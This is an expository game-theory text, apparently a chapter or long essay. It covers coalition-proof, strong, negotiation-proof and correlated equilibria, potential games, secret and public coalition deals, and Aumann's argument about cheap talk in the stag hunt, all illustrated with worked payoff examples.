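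The joining game of Konishi and colleagues, where three players each choose whether to join an activity, shows how the third step works. Its only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to join. With player 1 fixed at staying out, players 2 and 3 face a stag hunt in which they get 0.5 each if both join and 0 each if both stay out, while one who joins alone gets −2.5. The coalition-proof equilibrium of this two-player game is for both to join, so nobody joining fails the test for this pair. Since no other profile is a Nash equilibrium, the three-player game has no coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies.

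Moreno and Wooders define the same concept in terms of deviations. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all the smaller group's members. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of any size, including the whole population, has a self-enforcing deviation that makes every member better off. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Both allow only members of the deviating group to deviate further, a restriction that Xue (1999) criticises in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*.

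### What the potential can check

An agreement between two players is self-enforcing exactly when neither can raise the potential P by switching strategies alone, because with the outsiders fixed, each member's gain from switching equals the change in P. If each has only two strategies, this means P must not rise when either returns to their original strategy.

In the joining game, P is 0 when nobody joins and −2 when players 2 and 3 both join. If either then leaves, P falls to −2.5, so each would lose 0.5 by leaving, and both stay. The earlier fall from 0 to −2 doesn't affect whether they stay.

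Every finite two-player potential game has a coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies. We can find one by starting from any Nash equilibrium and moving to another whenever it gives both players higher payoffs. Both payoffs rise at every step, so the process ends. With three players, this argument fails because pairs can also break an agreement, and a potential no longer guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium, as the joining game shows.

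An agreement among three or more players can fail even if P falls whenever one member leaves. In the four-player example from Konishi and colleagues, no single player would break an agreement to play the potential maximiser, but players 1 and 2 gain by moving to b together. Neither would then go back, so the pair's deviation is self-enforcing and the profile with the highest potential isn't coalition-proof.

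Even with only two players, a coalition-proof equilibrium can have a lower potential than another equilibrium. In this example from Shinohara, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **b** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The potential P is 1 at (b, d) and 0 at the other three profiles. Both (a, c) and (b, d) are Nash equilibria, and (a, c) is the only coalition-proof one because it pays both players more. The agreement on (a, c) is fragile, though, because P does not change when one player deviates, so each player is indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it. Strategy b weakly dominates a for player 1, and d weakly dominates c for player 2. Shinohara has proposed a version of coalition-proof equilibrium that excludes weakly dominated strategies.

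### Between Nash and strong equilibrium

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because if no group has an improving joint deviation, no group has a self-enforcing one. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a single player's deviation always counts as self-enforcing. Neither coalition-proof nor k-strong equilibrium implies the other.

| Profile | Nash | 2-strong | Coalition-proof | Strong |
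|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma | yes | no | yes | no |
| All-B on the eight-player ring, a = 1.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| All-B on the eight-player ring, a = 2.5 | yes | no | no | no |
| All-A on the ring, any a above 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At a = 1.5, only the whole ring can gain by leaving all-B, and its move to all-A is self-enforcing because everyone then gets the highest payoff possible in the game. So all-B isn't coalition-proof. The same holds on a ring of a thousand players, even though all-B there resists every group of up to 999. A k-strong equilibrium limits the size of the groups but ignores whether their members would keep an agreement. Coalition-proofness takes this into account but allows groups of any size, which assumes that any number of people can talk to one another. That is easier to believe of eight people than of a thousand.

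In a common-interest game, coalition-proof equilibrium coincides with strong equilibrium. A profile is coalition-proof only if it gives the highest common payoff, since from any other profile everyone would gain by moving to one that does, and nobody would then want to leave.

In some other games, every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. Suppose each person decides how much to contribute to something they all share. Everyone benefits from the others' contributions, and the more the others give, the less each person wants to give. Shinohara cites an earlier proof, written with Quartieri, that the result holds for games of this kind, which also include standard models of competing producers.

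1. Suppose a group leaves a Nash equilibrium and every member gains. Each member must now be receiving more from the others than before. A member who wasn't could have done at least as well by changing their own contribution alone, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.
2. The others can only be giving more if some member of the group has raised their contribution.
3. That member now receives more from the others, so the best response is to give no more than at the start. They would gain by cutting back, and the group's plan isn't self-enforcing.

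A group could make all its members better off by giving more, but without enforcement its members would not keep to the plan.

### Three-player matching pennies

So far the agreements have been on pure strategies. The definition also covers players who randomise independently, but some games have no stable agreement even then. In Moreno and Wooders's example, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and players 1 and 2 lose one each.

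The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the opposite one. Players 1 and 2 can then switch sides together and raise their payoffs from −1 to 1 each. This is the most they can get, so neither would switch back. In the third equilibrium, each player tosses their own coin. All three match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. If both play heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and get 0 on average. Neither can do better by deviating alone, so this joint deviation is also self-enforcing. The game therefore has no coalition-proof equilibrium in independent strategies.

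It isn't a potential game either. Suppose all three players start on heads and player 2 stays there. Player 3 gains 4 by switching to tails. Player 1 then switches to tails and player 3 returns to heads, and neither move changes the mover's payoff. Finally, player 1 gains 2 by returning to heads. All three players are back on heads, but the movers have gained 6 in total. If each gain equaled the change in a potential, the total would be zero.

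#### A coin that two players share

Players 1 and 2 can toss one coin together, out of player 3's sight, and both play the result. If player 3 tosses a separate coin, all three match half the time and everyone gets 0 on average. No player or group can then gain by deviating. If player 1 or 2 deviated alone, the three would never match and the deviator would lose a penny for certain. Players 1 and 2 can't gain together, because all three match at most half the time whatever they do. Player 3 does equally well with heads or tails, and neither of the others would join player 3 in deviating, because player 3 gains only when they lose.

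Moreno and Wooders show that this is the only stable agreement. In any agreement that player 3 has no reason to break alone, player 3 gets at least 0 on average, because either always playing heads or always playing tails would give at least that much. Players 1 and 2 therefore get at most 0, and they can't get less because they could switch to the shared coin, which guarantees them exactly 0. Player 3 must also choose each side half the time, or players 1 and 2 could gain by both always playing the side player 3 chooses more often. The remaining conditions fix all the probabilities.

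Their general version lets an agreement be any lottery over profiles. A mediator draws a profile and sends each player a sealed envelope with that player's part in it. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. A group deviates by sending its unopened envelopes to its own mediator, who reads them and issues new instructions. The agreement is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation of this kind that benefits all its members, with self-enforcing defined recursively as before. For two players, the coalition-proof agreements are the correlated equilibria for which no other correlated equilibrium makes both players better off, and at least one always exists.

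Correlation can also make an agreement unstable. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. This is a potential game, and in one Nash equilibrium each firm enters with probability 1/2 and loses 0.5 on average. With independent strategies this equilibrium is coalition-proof, because in each of the other two equilibria one firm loses 1, which is more than it loses here.

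The firms can do better by talking first, with no mediator. Each firm announces "enter" with probability 3/4 and "stay out" otherwise. If exactly one firm announces "enter", both do as they announced. Otherwise, each enters with probability 1/2. This is also an equilibrium, and it lowers each firm's average loss to 5/16. The firms' choices are no longer independent, because each depends on the other's announcement. Both firms would leave the original agreement for this one and then keep to it.

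### When a coalition-proof equilibrium exists

A shared lottery doesn't always produce a stable agreement. Moreno and Wooders show this in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, using a three-player game from Einy and Peleg (1992). Any two players can agree on strategies that give one of them 3, the other 2, and the third player 0. Player 1 can get the 3 with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. The payoffs never total more than 5, so under any agreement somebody averages at most 5/3. If that is player 1, player 3 averages at most 2.6, so both gain by switching to the strategies that give them 2 and 3 respectively. Player 1 might then try for 3 by leaving player 3 and matching player 2's choice, but player 2, still following the original agreement, makes the right choice too rarely for this to average more than 5/3. The pair's deviation therefore holds. The same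 argument works whichever player does worst, so no agreement is coalition-proof. Liu and colleagues prove that a coalition-proof agreement may still not exist if players must commit to any deviation before they see their instructions.

Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, gives another example. Three players vote on how to divide a dollar, and a division passes if at least two vote for it. If every vote gives each player at least a quarter, all three also get $100. Nobody wants to lose the $100, so they compete only for the last quarter. In any proposed division, some two players together get at most two-thirds of that quarter. They can vote together to take all of it, and neither would gain by leaving the other, so every division is open to a new deal. Ambrus's own solution lets groups agree only on which strategies to avoid. Here the players agree not to vote for any division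 that gives someone less than a quarter, and all other votes remain possible. This solution always leaves each player at least one strategy, but its predictions are less precise.

#### A sufficient condition

Moreno and Wooders give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy, possibly randomised, gives the player more whatever the others do. Suppose we remove all strictly dominated strategies, then any that are strictly dominated in the game that remains, and so on until there are none left to remove. If one agreement that uses only the surviving strategies gives every player at least as much as any other such agreement, it is coalition-proof.

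The proof shows that no self-enforcing plan by two or more players can use a deleted strategy. Suppose a plan does, and take whichever of its strategies was deleted first. Everything else in the plan was still available then, so some alternative did better against all of it. The member assigned the deleted strategy would gain by switching to that alternative, so the plan isn't self-enforcing. Self-enforcing plans can therefore use only surviving strategies, and no plan that uses them can give any member more. A single player can't gain either, because a best response to surviving strategies also survives.

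In the prisoner's dilemma only defection survives deletion, so mutual defection is coalition-proof. On the ring nothing gets deleted, and all-A gives every player the highest possible payoff, so all-A is also coalition-proof.

In *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results for games in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. If such a game has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof. If each player also benefits when the others do more, the highest equilibrium is the only coalition-proof one. In both cases the equilibrium is strongly coalition-proof, meaning that one member acting alone can undo any joint deviation that tempts a group. Moreno and Wooders show that, for finite games, these results follow from their condition.

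The stag hunt on a network that Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos study is a game of this kind. Cooperating is more attractive when more neighbours cooperate, and a player never loses when a neighbour starts cooperating. When the difficulty θ is below 1, the only coalition-proof equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate. At any other profile, all the players who aren't cooperating could switch together and gain, and everyone would then have their highest possible payoff. For θ between 1/2 and 1, the potential is highest when nobody cooperates, so choosing the equilibrium that maximizes the potential gives the opposite answer.

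### Before or after the envelopes are opened

Moreno and Wooders assume that groups plan deviations before the mediator's recommendations arrive, whereas Einy and Peleg assume that they plan afterwards, when each member knows their own recommendation. Einy and Peleg count a deviation only if every member gains whatever the recommendations are. In Chicken, this makes some agreements stable that would fail if the players planned earlier.

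| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players agree to a lottery that draws (T, L), (T, R) or (B, L) with probability 1/3 each, so both expect 5. A lottery that draws (T, L) with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each would give both an expected payoff of 5.25, and neither player would gain by disobeying it. Before receiving their recommendations, the players would therefore agree to switch to the second lottery. Afterwards, a player 1 who has been told to play B knows their payoff will be 7, the highest in the game, and won't agree to any change.

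Einy and Peleg's rule also leaves a stable agreement in their own three-player game, which has none when groups plan first. The agreement is a lottery that selects each pair's deal with probability 1/3. For every pair, one possible draw already gives a member 3, so no pair can gain at every draw. Bloch and Dutta (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria, Incomplete Information and Coalitional Deviations*, find this requirement too strict. They let a group deviate in some circumstances and not others, provided that the members' willingness to deviate is believable evidence of what they have learned. Under their rule, players 1 and 2 sometimes gain by leaving the lottery agreement.

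Planning afterwards can also break an agreement that would survive planning beforehand. Heller (*All-Stage Strong Correlated Equilibrium*, 2009) adapts a two-player game from Bloch and Dutta in which player 1 chooses a1, a2 or a3 and player 2 chooses b1, b2 or b3.

| Profile | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 6 | 6 |
| (a3, b3) | 3 | 3 |
| (a2, b1) or (a2, b2) | 2 | 2 |
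| (a1, b3) | 0 | 7 |
| (a1, b2) | −2 | 0 |
| any other | 0 | 0 |

The agreement draws (a1, b1) with probability 1/2, and (a2, b1) and (a2, b2) with probability 1/4 each. Both players expect 4. No correlated equilibrium gives player 1 more than that, so none is better for both players, and the agreement is coalition-proof if they plan before receiving their instructions. But when player 1 is told to play a2, both players are about to get 2. Player 1 can tell player 2 this and propose (a3, b3), which gives them 3 each and which neither would deviate from on their own. Player 2 has good reason to believe player 1, because a player 1 told to play a1 expects 6 and wouldn't make the offer.

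The players can't make that switch part of the original plan, because if player 1 never played a2, player 2 would know that b1 always comes with a1 and would switch to b3 to get 7 instead of 6. The possibility of getting 2 keeps player 2 from breaking the agreement when 6 is available. Bloch and Dutta's original version of the game has no stable agreement if players can plan afterwards. The players would abandon any lottery that sometimes leads to (a2, b2) whenever that profile came up. The only other correlated equilibrium is to play (a3, b3) every time, and both players would rather adopt one of those lotteries.

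Strong agreements don't depend on timing in this way. Heller proves that an agreement that resists every group deviation planned beforehand also resists those planned at any later stage. If a group's members would all want to deviate after learning something, they could have agreed in advance to deviate only in that case, and all of them would have expected to gain. The argument fails for coalition-proof agreements because the advance plan may not be self-enforcing, as in Heller's game.

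Whether a group can lie to the mediator also depends on when its members can plan together. Moreno and Wooders change three-player matching pennies so that chance sets player 1's coin and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 reports the side to a mediator, who tells player 2 to match it and player 3 to choose the opposite. The three coins therefore never all match, and players 1 and 2 always lose. They can win if player 1 reports the wrong side and player 2 does the opposite of what the mediator says, because all three coins then match. Under Einy and Peleg's rule, groups plan only after truthful reports have gone in, so the original agreement survives.

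The ring game avoids these complications. Bloch and Dutta prove that a coalition-proof agreement exists, even when groups plan after the recommendations arrive, in any two-action game where players are never worse off when more others choose the same action as they do. On the ring, all-A is such an agreement because it already gives everyone their highest payoff, so no group has a reason to renegotiate.

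## What outsiders do after a private agreement

Every member of a group can keep an agreement and still lose by it, because outsiders may respond. Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores these responses, since it assumes that only the group's own members may deviate again. How realistic this assumption is depends on what outsiders know and whether they can still change their actions.

### A deal that comes undone

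A three-player game from Konishi and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Each player has two actions worth considering, since any other costs 10.

- Player 1 can choose a, which costs nothing, or c, which costs 3.5.
- Player 2 can choose b, which costs nothing, or c, which costs 0.5.
- Player 3 can choose c, which costs nothing, or d, which costs 0.5.

Players affect each other's payoffs only when they choose the same action. Players 1 and 2 each gain 3 from matching each other, players 1 and 3 each gain 1, and players 2 and 3 each lose 2. At the only Nash equilibrium, players 1, 2 and 3 choose a, b and c respectively, and everyone gets 0.

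Suppose players 1 and 2 agree to meet at c, where player 3 already is. Player 1 gains 3 + 1 and loses 3.5, which leaves 0.5. Player 2 gains 3 and loses 0.5 + 2, which also leaves 0.5. Either would get 0 by going back alone, so neither wants to. The agreement is self-enforcing in the coalition-proof sense and rules out the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the game has neither a strong nor a coalition-proof equilibrium.

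Player 3 took no part in the agreement, but its payoff drops from 0 to −1. It can limit the loss to 0.5 by switching to d. Player 1 then loses the benefit of player 3's company and falls to −0.5, while player 2 rises to 2.5.

| Move | Actions of players 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 go to c together | c, c, c | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | −2 |
| 3 leaves for d | c, c, d | −0.5, 2.5, −0.5 | −1.5 |
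| 1 goes back to a | a, c, d | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 goes back to b | a, b, d | 0, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 goes back to c | a, b, c | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

After the pair's move, single improving switches must bring play back to where it began, because in any finite potential game they end at a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one. The pair's joint move lowers P by 2, and the four single switches then raise it by 0.5 each, restoring its original value.

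The agreement may still benefit players 1 and 2 while it lasts. If each of the four temporary profiles lasts a day, player 1 breaks even over the four days, player 2 gains 2.5 and player 3 loses 2.5. If player 3 takes longer to notice, player 1 gains too. Once everyone is back at the start, players 1 and 2 have the same reason to meet at c again, so players who look only one step ahead could repeat the cycle forever.

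The potential gives a partial test of whether play can return to the start after a joint move. If the move raises P, later single switches can't bring play back, because P would have to fall. They could still lead to another equilibrium that the members like less. If the move lowers P, a return is possible but not certain. The pair's switch on the eight-player ring with a = 2.5 also lowers P, but play goes on to all-A instead of returning to all-B. Unlike the three-player game, the ring has a second equilibrium that play can reach.

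Demuynck, Herings and Seel (2023), in *Potentials in Social Environments*, study potentials for settings where groups can move as well as individuals. Their framework specifies the possible states and which groups can move play from one state to another. The strictest of their six kinds of potential must rise at every improving move by any permitted group. If a finite game has one, every sequence of improving moves ends at a state that no permitted group can improve on. The weakest kind must rise at one or more improving moves from each state that has any, which guarantees at least one route to such a state. If pairs may move, the three-player game doesn't have even the weakest kind, because the profile with the highest potential could have no improving move, and every profile in the game has one.

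Short-sighted groups don't always cycle through the same arrangements. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study people who divide themselves into groups, care about how everyone else is grouped, and judge a move only by its immediate result. They find a condition that guarantees that a stable division exists and, for one class of preferences, that play reaches one.

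### Where the insiders-only rule goes wrong

Xue uses a series of small games to criticize coalition-proof equilibrium for allowing only insiders to respond to an agreement and for treating players as short-sighted. None of the games below has an exact potential, but neither objection depends on that, so both also apply to potential games.

In two of the games, player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses A or B. Players 1 and 2 consider switching together from U and L to D and R. If they do, player 3 then switches from A to B. The payoffs at each step are as follows.

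| Profile | Xue's Table 1 | Xue's Table 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start: U, L, A | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| After the pair's switch: D, R, A | 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| After player 3's reply: D, R, B | 1, 4, 1 | 3, 4, 1 |

In Table 1, the pair's deal gives each of them a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and neither would break it alone. The starting profile is therefore not coalition-proof. But player 3 gains by replying with B, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1. If player 1 expects this reply, they reject the deal, and it no longer counts against the starting profile.

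In Table 3, the pair gains nothing from the switch itself. The starting profile is a strong equilibrium, so it passes every test described so far. But the switch leaves player 3 with 0, so player 3 replies with B to get 1, and players 1 and 2 finish with 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 switch only to prompt this reply, so a definition that holds outsiders' strategies fixed can't account for the move.

In Table 2, which Xue takes from Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, the difficulty comes from an insider. Players 1 and 2 each have three strategies and player 3 has two. Everyone gets 2 at the only coalition-proof equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 could move together to a profile that gives them 3 each and player 3 nothing. Coalition-proofness rules out this agreement because player 1 would then switch again to get 4. But player 2 would also get 4, so the second switch ought to make the agreement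 more attractive to both.

The original agreement does survive in Xue's analysis, but for a different reason. Player 3 gets nothing at the pair's new profile and can switch strategies so that everyone gets 0. All three would then agree to return to the original profile, which gives them 2 each, so the pair can't expect to keep its gain.

### Looking ahead to the end

Xue proposes negotiation-proof equilibrium as a replacement. The players talk openly before they play. A group can object to a proposed profile by announcing what its members will do if everyone else follows it, and any other group can then object, including one made up partly or wholly of outsiders. When the objections stop, everyone plays once. Because the announcements are not binding, the final profile must be a Nash equilibrium, though the profiles proposed along the way need not be.

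The formal definition works with whole sequences of objections.

1. A path is a sequence of profiles in which each step is a switch by some group, and every member of that group prefers the path's final profile to the one they are leaving. Only paths that end at a Nash equilibrium count. Staying at a Nash equilibrium is a path with no steps.
2. Path Y dominates path X if some group can step from a profile on X to a profile on Y and all its members prefer the end of Y to the end of X.
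3. A stable set of paths contains no path that dominates another path in the set, and for every path outside the set it contains one that dominates it.
4. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof, relative to a stable set, if staying there belongs to the set.

If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, every path ends there, so no path can dominate another and the equilibrium is negotiation-proof. The three-player game of Konishi and colleagues is such a game. Players 1 and 2 know that if they meet at c, everyone will end up back at 0, so they have no reason to move there. Negotiation-proofness therefore gives a prediction in a game that has no strong or coalition-proof equilibrium.

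In Table 1 both Nash equilibria are negotiation-proof, including the one that coalition-proofness rejects. In Table 3 only the profile reached through player 3's reply is negotiation-proof. On the ring the only negotiation-proof equilibrium is all-A, because it Pareto-dominates every other Nash equilibrium, and Xue proves that such an equilibrium is always the only negotiation-proof one.

Players also have to consider who might leave a path halfway. Xue changes Table 3 by giving player 1 a third strategy, M. After the pair's switch, player 1 can play M and get 4, which leaves player 2 with 0 and player 3 with 1. Player 3 has no reason to respond, since B would then give them 0. Player 2 therefore refuses to switch, even though the path to payoffs of 3 and 4 still exists. Xue points out that a method that only checks whether a better profile is reachable would miss this.

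#### How much the theory asks of the players

Negotiation-proofness assumes that everyone hears every objection and reasons through the whole chain of objections. It also assumes that groups are optimistic, since a group objects if some stable path would leave it better off, even though the other players might follow a different path.

In the battle of the sexes, for example, two players get 2 and 1 if they coordinate on one option, 1 and 2 if they coordinate on the other, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. When they fail, each wants the other to give in. There are two stable sets, one for each player getting their way, and each equilibrium is negotiation-proof only relative to its own set. In Xue's weaker version, a path cannot rule out another if the two dominate each other, directly or through a chain. This version keeps both equilibria here and at least one in every finite game,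 but its predictions are less definite.

Chwe had earlier defined farsighted stability for groups that can't bind themselves, act publicly, and consider the whole chain of reactions that their move might set off, however long. A profile belongs to the largest consistent set if, whenever a group leaves it, play might end at a profile in the set where some member of the group is no better off than before. The possibility of such an ending is enough to deter the group.

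This set can include profiles that aren't Nash equilibria. In Moreno and Wooders's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 2. If pairs can move together, the set contains only mutual cooperation. A player who defects expects the other to defect in reply and both then to return to cooperation, which leaves the defector with the same 1 as before. That reasoning holds only if the other player can reply before the payoffs become final. If both players choose once and simultaneously, a lone defector gets 2.

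#### Which replies to fear

Other definitions differ in which replies a group must guard against. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) first uses the most cautious rule, which counts a deviation only if it benefits the group whatever the remaining players do. It then considers a less cautious rule that ignores replies those players wouldn't rationally choose.

Both rules stop the deal in the three-player game, because player 3 gains by leaving, which would hurt player 1. If d lowered player 3's payoff by 2 instead of 0.5, player 3 would rather stay at c and get −1. The most cautious rule would still stop the deal, because player 3 could leave, but the other rule would allow it, and the deal would last.

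*On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026) takes a similar approach to repeated play. A group deviates only if every member strictly prefers every continuation that the theory allows after the deviation. On the ring with a = 2.5, the pair's deal passes even the most cautious test, because their link gives each of them a higher payoff than B did, whatever the other six players do.

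### When insiders are the only ones who can react

The restriction to insiders is right if the agreement is secret and everyone plays once. Player 3 then chooses c, expecting the others to play a and b, and learns of the deal only from the payoffs, when it is too late to respond. Players 1 and 2 get 0.5 each, and only they could have upset the deal, because only they knew about it. Xue describes the idea behind coalition-proof equilibrium in much the same way, with a group that reaches an agreement, leaves the negotiation and never speaks to the others again. However, the free discussion that Bernheim and colleagues assume could equally well be public.

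Even if the conversation is secret, player 3 may not stay at c, because player 3 knows the payoffs and can guess that the others have a reason to meet. Choosing d gives player 3 −0.5 either way, while c gives −1 if there is a deal and 0 if there isn't. So player 3 should stay at c only if a deal seems less likely than not. Player 1 gets 0.5 from the deal if player 3 is at c and −0.5 otherwise, so player 1 should agree only if player 3 is more likely than not to be at c. If player 3 expects the deal, player 3 should leave c, so player 1 should refuse. If player 3 expects the refusal, player 3 should stay, which makes the deal profitable again. The players can reason through this whole cycle before anyone moves. Holding outsiders fixed therefore assumes both that they haven't heard of the deal and that they still expect the others to keep the original agreement.

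Secrecy also lets some members of the group propose a second deal to an outsider who doesn't know about the first, a possibility the restriction ignores. Xue reports that Chakravorti and Kahn built an equilibrium concept on this idea. In it, the outsider can't tell what has already happened, so they join only if any action by the new group that would hurt a recruit would also hurt a recruiter. Arce, also cited by Xue, went further and reversed the restriction, arguing that political coalitions usually grow by adding members.

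#### What the members themselves might do

Even when outsiders' responses are ignored, definitions differ on which agreements the members would keep. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, compares two conditions. A deviation is Nash stable if, once it is made, no member can gain by switching alone to any other strategy. It is irreversible if no member can gain by switching alone back to their old strategy, even though they are able to.

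Shinohara's example has two players who each choose a number from 0 to 5.6. At one Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and each gets 6. If both switch to 0, each gets 10. A player who goes back to 5 while the other stays at 0 gets about 9.89, so the switch is irreversible. But a player who goes to 5.6 instead gets about 10.02, so the switch isn't Nash stable. The equilibrium at 5 therefore fails if a deal only has to be irreversible, but survives if the deal must be Nash stable.

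Shinohara regards Nash stability as the minimum requirement for a non-binding agreement, because players who are free to return to their old strategies are also free to choose any other. Irreversibility would be enough if the old strategy were their only alternative. For a player on the ring who has switched from B to A, B is the only alternative, so the two conditions are the same.

Shinohara's scheme defines each equilibrium concept by which groups may deviate and which deviations they may make. Allowing every group to make any deviation gives strong equilibrium. Allowing every group to make only irreversible deviations gives what Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call near-strong equilibrium. Requiring deviations to be Nash stable gives semi-strong equilibrium, which is still at least as demanding as coalition-proof equilibrium because it ignores further deviations by smaller groups within the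 deviating one. The equilibrium of the three-player game satisfies none of the four concepts, because the deal between players 1 and 2 meets both of Shinohara's conditions, and neither condition refers to player 3. The assumptions behind each concept, and their implications for that equilibrium, are as follows.

| Circumstances | Concept that fits | Does the equilibrium at 0 survive? |
|---|---|---|
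| Secret deal, one round of play, deviating group can bind its members | strong | no |
| The same, but members can go back to their old strategies and do nothing else | near-strong | no |
| Secret deal, one round of play, members free to do anything | coalition-proof | no |
| Open talks, then one round of play | negotiation-proof | yes |
| Public moves, with unlimited replies | Chwe's largest consistent set | yes |

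Strong equilibrium makes sense only in the odd case where a breakaway group can make a binding agreement but the population as a whole can't. Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, points out that if binding agreements are available, there is no need to consider only Nash equilibria. Players in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, could sign a contract to cooperate.

#### Moves that nobody can undo

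Sometimes players can't reverse a move, for example because they have signed a year's lease. The effect on an agreement depends on which players can't reverse their moves. Suppose that in the three-player game each player can switch only once. Players 1 and 2 meet at c, and player 3 then uses their only switch to leave for d. Player 1 can't go back to a and is left with −0.5, while player 2 keeps 2.5. Neither could have broken the agreement, and player 1 would have done better not to make it.

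If player 3 is the one leasing c, the deal works even if it is public. Player 3 would like to leave c but can't, so players 1 and 2 each keep their 0.5 until the lease runs out.

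## Whether promises are believed

An agreement that nobody would break while the others keep it can still fail if its members doubt one another. The definition of coalition-proof equilibrium assumes that every member expects the others to do as they agreed, so it doesn't test for this. If the members can't sign a contract, only talk can settle their doubts. Economists call this cheap talk because it binds nobody and doesn't directly affect payoffs. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that in some games such talk should make no difference.

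### Aumann's argument

Aumann's example is the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0 described earlier. Suppose the hunters talk beforehand and agree on the stag.

1. A hunter who means to hunt stag wants the partner to do the same, because that makes the difference between 9 and 0.
2. A hunter who means to hunt hare also wants the partner to hunt stag. Nobody then competes for the hares, and the hare hunter gets 8 instead of 7.
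3. Proposing the stag can only make the partner more likely to hunt it, so a hunter would propose it whatever they meant to do.
4. The partner knows this, and so learns nothing from the proposal about what the speaker means to do.
5. Both hunters are therefore as unsure after talking as they were before. A hunter who was less than 7/8 sure of the partner still does better with the hare.

An agreement on the stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Aumann put it (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*). Aumann concluded that the agreement isn't self-enforcing, using the term more strictly than it is used in coalition-proof equilibrium. Neither hunter would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it, but making the agreement gives neither of them a new reason to expect the other to keep it.

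John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players choose among equilibria gave priority to the equilibrium with higher payoffs for everyone. Charness reports that Harsanyi, after thinking further about Aumann's argument, dropped that criterion in 1995 and kept only risk dominance, which selects hare in this game.

### Promises people would keep and promises people would mean

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Equivalently, the promised action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true.

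| Promise | Would the speaker keep it if believed? | Would only a sincere speaker want it believed? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to that restaurant", between friends who want to eat together | yes | yes |
| "I'll cooperate", in the prisoner's dilemma | no | no |
| "I'll hunt stag", in Aumann's game | yes | no |
| "I'll hunt stag", with the 4/1/0 payoffs | yes | an insincere speaker doesn't care |
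| "I'll switch to A", between neighbours on the all-B ring with a = 2.5 | yes | yes |

Farrell and Rabin hold that a credible promise must at least be self-committing, which rules out a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Aumann's game shows that this condition may not be enough.

With the 4/1/0 payoffs, a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the partner does. The second step of Aumann's argument then fails, because a hunter who plans to take the hare gains nothing by getting the partner to hunt the stag. The hunter loses nothing either, so a slight dislike of lying would be enough to prevent a false promise. In Aumann's game, that dislike would have to outweigh a gain of up to 1.

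On the ring, by contrast, a player who plans to stay on B wants her neighbours to stay too, because she gets 1 from each neighbour who plays B and nothing from one who plays A. She would lose by persuading a neighbour to switch to A, so the neighbour has good reason to take seriously a proposal that they both switch.

The potential P doesn't determine which of these cases applies. Suppose each hunter in Aumann's game gets a fixed amount less whenever the partner hunts stag. Each hunter's gain from changing their own choice stays the same, so P, the equilibria and the required confidence of 7/8 do too. If the reduction is 1, the payoffs are 8 for a shared stag, 7 for a hare in any case and 0 for hunting stag alone. A hare hunter then no longer cares what the partner does, and so has no reason to mislead them. If the reduction is 1.5, each hunter gets 7.5 from a shared stag, two hare hunters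 get 7 each, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 6.5, so only a hunter who intends to hunt stag would propose it.

### Why hunters might believe each other anyway

Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still do a lot to get the hunters to choose the stag. One reason is that step 3 imagines a hunter who has already decided what to hunt. Farrell wrote in 1988 that the argument is compelling if a player chooses the move before the message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A hunter who hasn't yet decided, and who expects the partner to believe a promise, expects 9 from the stag and 8 from the hare, and so would promise the stag and keep the promise. Someone who promises the stag and takes the hare must doubt that the promise worked. Charness points out that both views are consistent, because hunters' expectations about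 whether promises will work are self-fulfilling.

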